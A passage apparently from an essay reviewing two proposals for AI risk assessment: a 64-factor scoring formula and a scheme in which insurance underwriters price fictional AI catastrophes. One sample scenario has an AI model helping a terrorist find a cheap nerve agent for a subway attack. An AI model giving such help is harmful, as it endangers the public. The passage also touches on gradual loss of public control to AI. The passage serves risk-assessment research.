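*Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) draws on earlier research to explain how psychology and office politics make AI risk assessments fail. Optimism leads teams to underestimate the chance of failure. The first estimate mentioned tends to influence later ones, and assessors who already believe the system is safe look for evidence that it is. A high risk rating may delay a launch or require spending on safeguards, which gives people a reason to choose a lower one. After several small decisions to go ahead despite concerns, a team may come to regard the higher risk as normal.

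Organisations also lack people who understand both AI and risk. In a hospital, the doctors may know the medical dangers and the data scientists may know the software, but perhaps nobody can assess the two together. Requiring assessments to cover more harms would make this shortage worse.

Murphy and Matthews want assessors to replace general impressions with 64 factors that someone can check. Instead of asking how likely a system is to be biased, a team would ask whether anyone has tested it for bias, how varied the people it affects are, and how often similar problems have occurred. Each relevant factor adds roughly one point to a rating that starts at 1 and ends at 5. The team could then calculate

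risk score = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness ÷ 5)

This makes the reasoning easier to audit, but the formula suits ordinary business risks better than catastrophes. If a company gives its controls the top rating of 5, the risk score is zero, however severe the harm. If it rates them 4, an unlikely catastrophe (likelihood 1, impact 5) scores 1, the same as a frequent nuisance (likelihood 5, impact 1). X's "low risk" rating for child abuse material also depended on the company's confidence in its own controls.

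The paper acknowledges that the 64 factors are untested. Its evidence on failures is mostly second-hand. One example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440m in an hour because of faulty software. The loss may have been as much a failure of engineering as of risk assessment.

### Asking insurers to price a catastrophe

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to examine disasters that have never happened. It starts from an existing exercise in which the American government, under a federal programme for terrorism insurance, gives insurers a detailed fictional attack and asks what it would cost them. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with the amount of explosive and the wind direction specified.

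The procedure for AI would have these steps:

1. An agency, which could be a public body, a non-profit or an insurance firm, writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe.
2. Experienced underwriters, the people who price insurance, estimate how likely it is and how much it would cost.
3. The underwriters also revise their estimates as real events occur.
4. The agency combines the estimates and publishes them with the story.
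5. It then writes another story and starts again.

In one of the paper's sample stories, a terrorist uses an AI model to find a nerve agent that is cheap to make, produces it in a borrowed laboratory and leaves traces in twenty New York subway cars, exposing 5,000 passengers. The most useful stories include a point where a different action, such as the model refusing to help, would have prevented the disaster. The exercise can then suggest safeguards as well as produce a number.

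The agency can use the underwriters' answers to calculate an expected yearly loss, like those calculated earlier for the grid software. The figure would be imprecise, but a regulator could compare it with the cost of staged updates.

Carpenter and colleagues want the storytellers and the underwriters to work independently. This is sensible, since the physicists who judged the Brookhaven collider had an interest in the experiment. The proposal also addresses two of the arguments for narrow scope. A regulator could easily check whether a company or insurer had responded to a set scenario, and a software firm wouldn't have to estimate the cost of a national blackout on its own.

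Choosing the right amount of detail is harder. Underwriters need to know where the bomb goes off to estimate the damage, but the chance of that exact attack on that exact morning is almost zero. They have to treat the scenario as an example of a wider class, and their estimate depends on how wide they make it. Carpenter and colleagues ask which details are enough for a good estimate. They also accept that the method can't remove the deepest uncertainty, because nobody will think of some disasters until they happen. Underwriters have little experience of AI catastrophes, so their independence may be more useful than their expertise.

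The paper's list of possible catastrophes includes new pathogens and coordinated failures of electricity grids, so the method would suit two of the three harms in the table. It suits gradual loss of public control less well. The mathematics allows for losses that build up steadily, but underwriters following the procedure answer questions about particular events. The losses in the terrorism exercise include damaged property, interrupted business and medical bills, and a country that can no longer direct its own ministries may have none of these. A body that can inspect many ministries at once, such as a national audit office, could probably assess that harm better.
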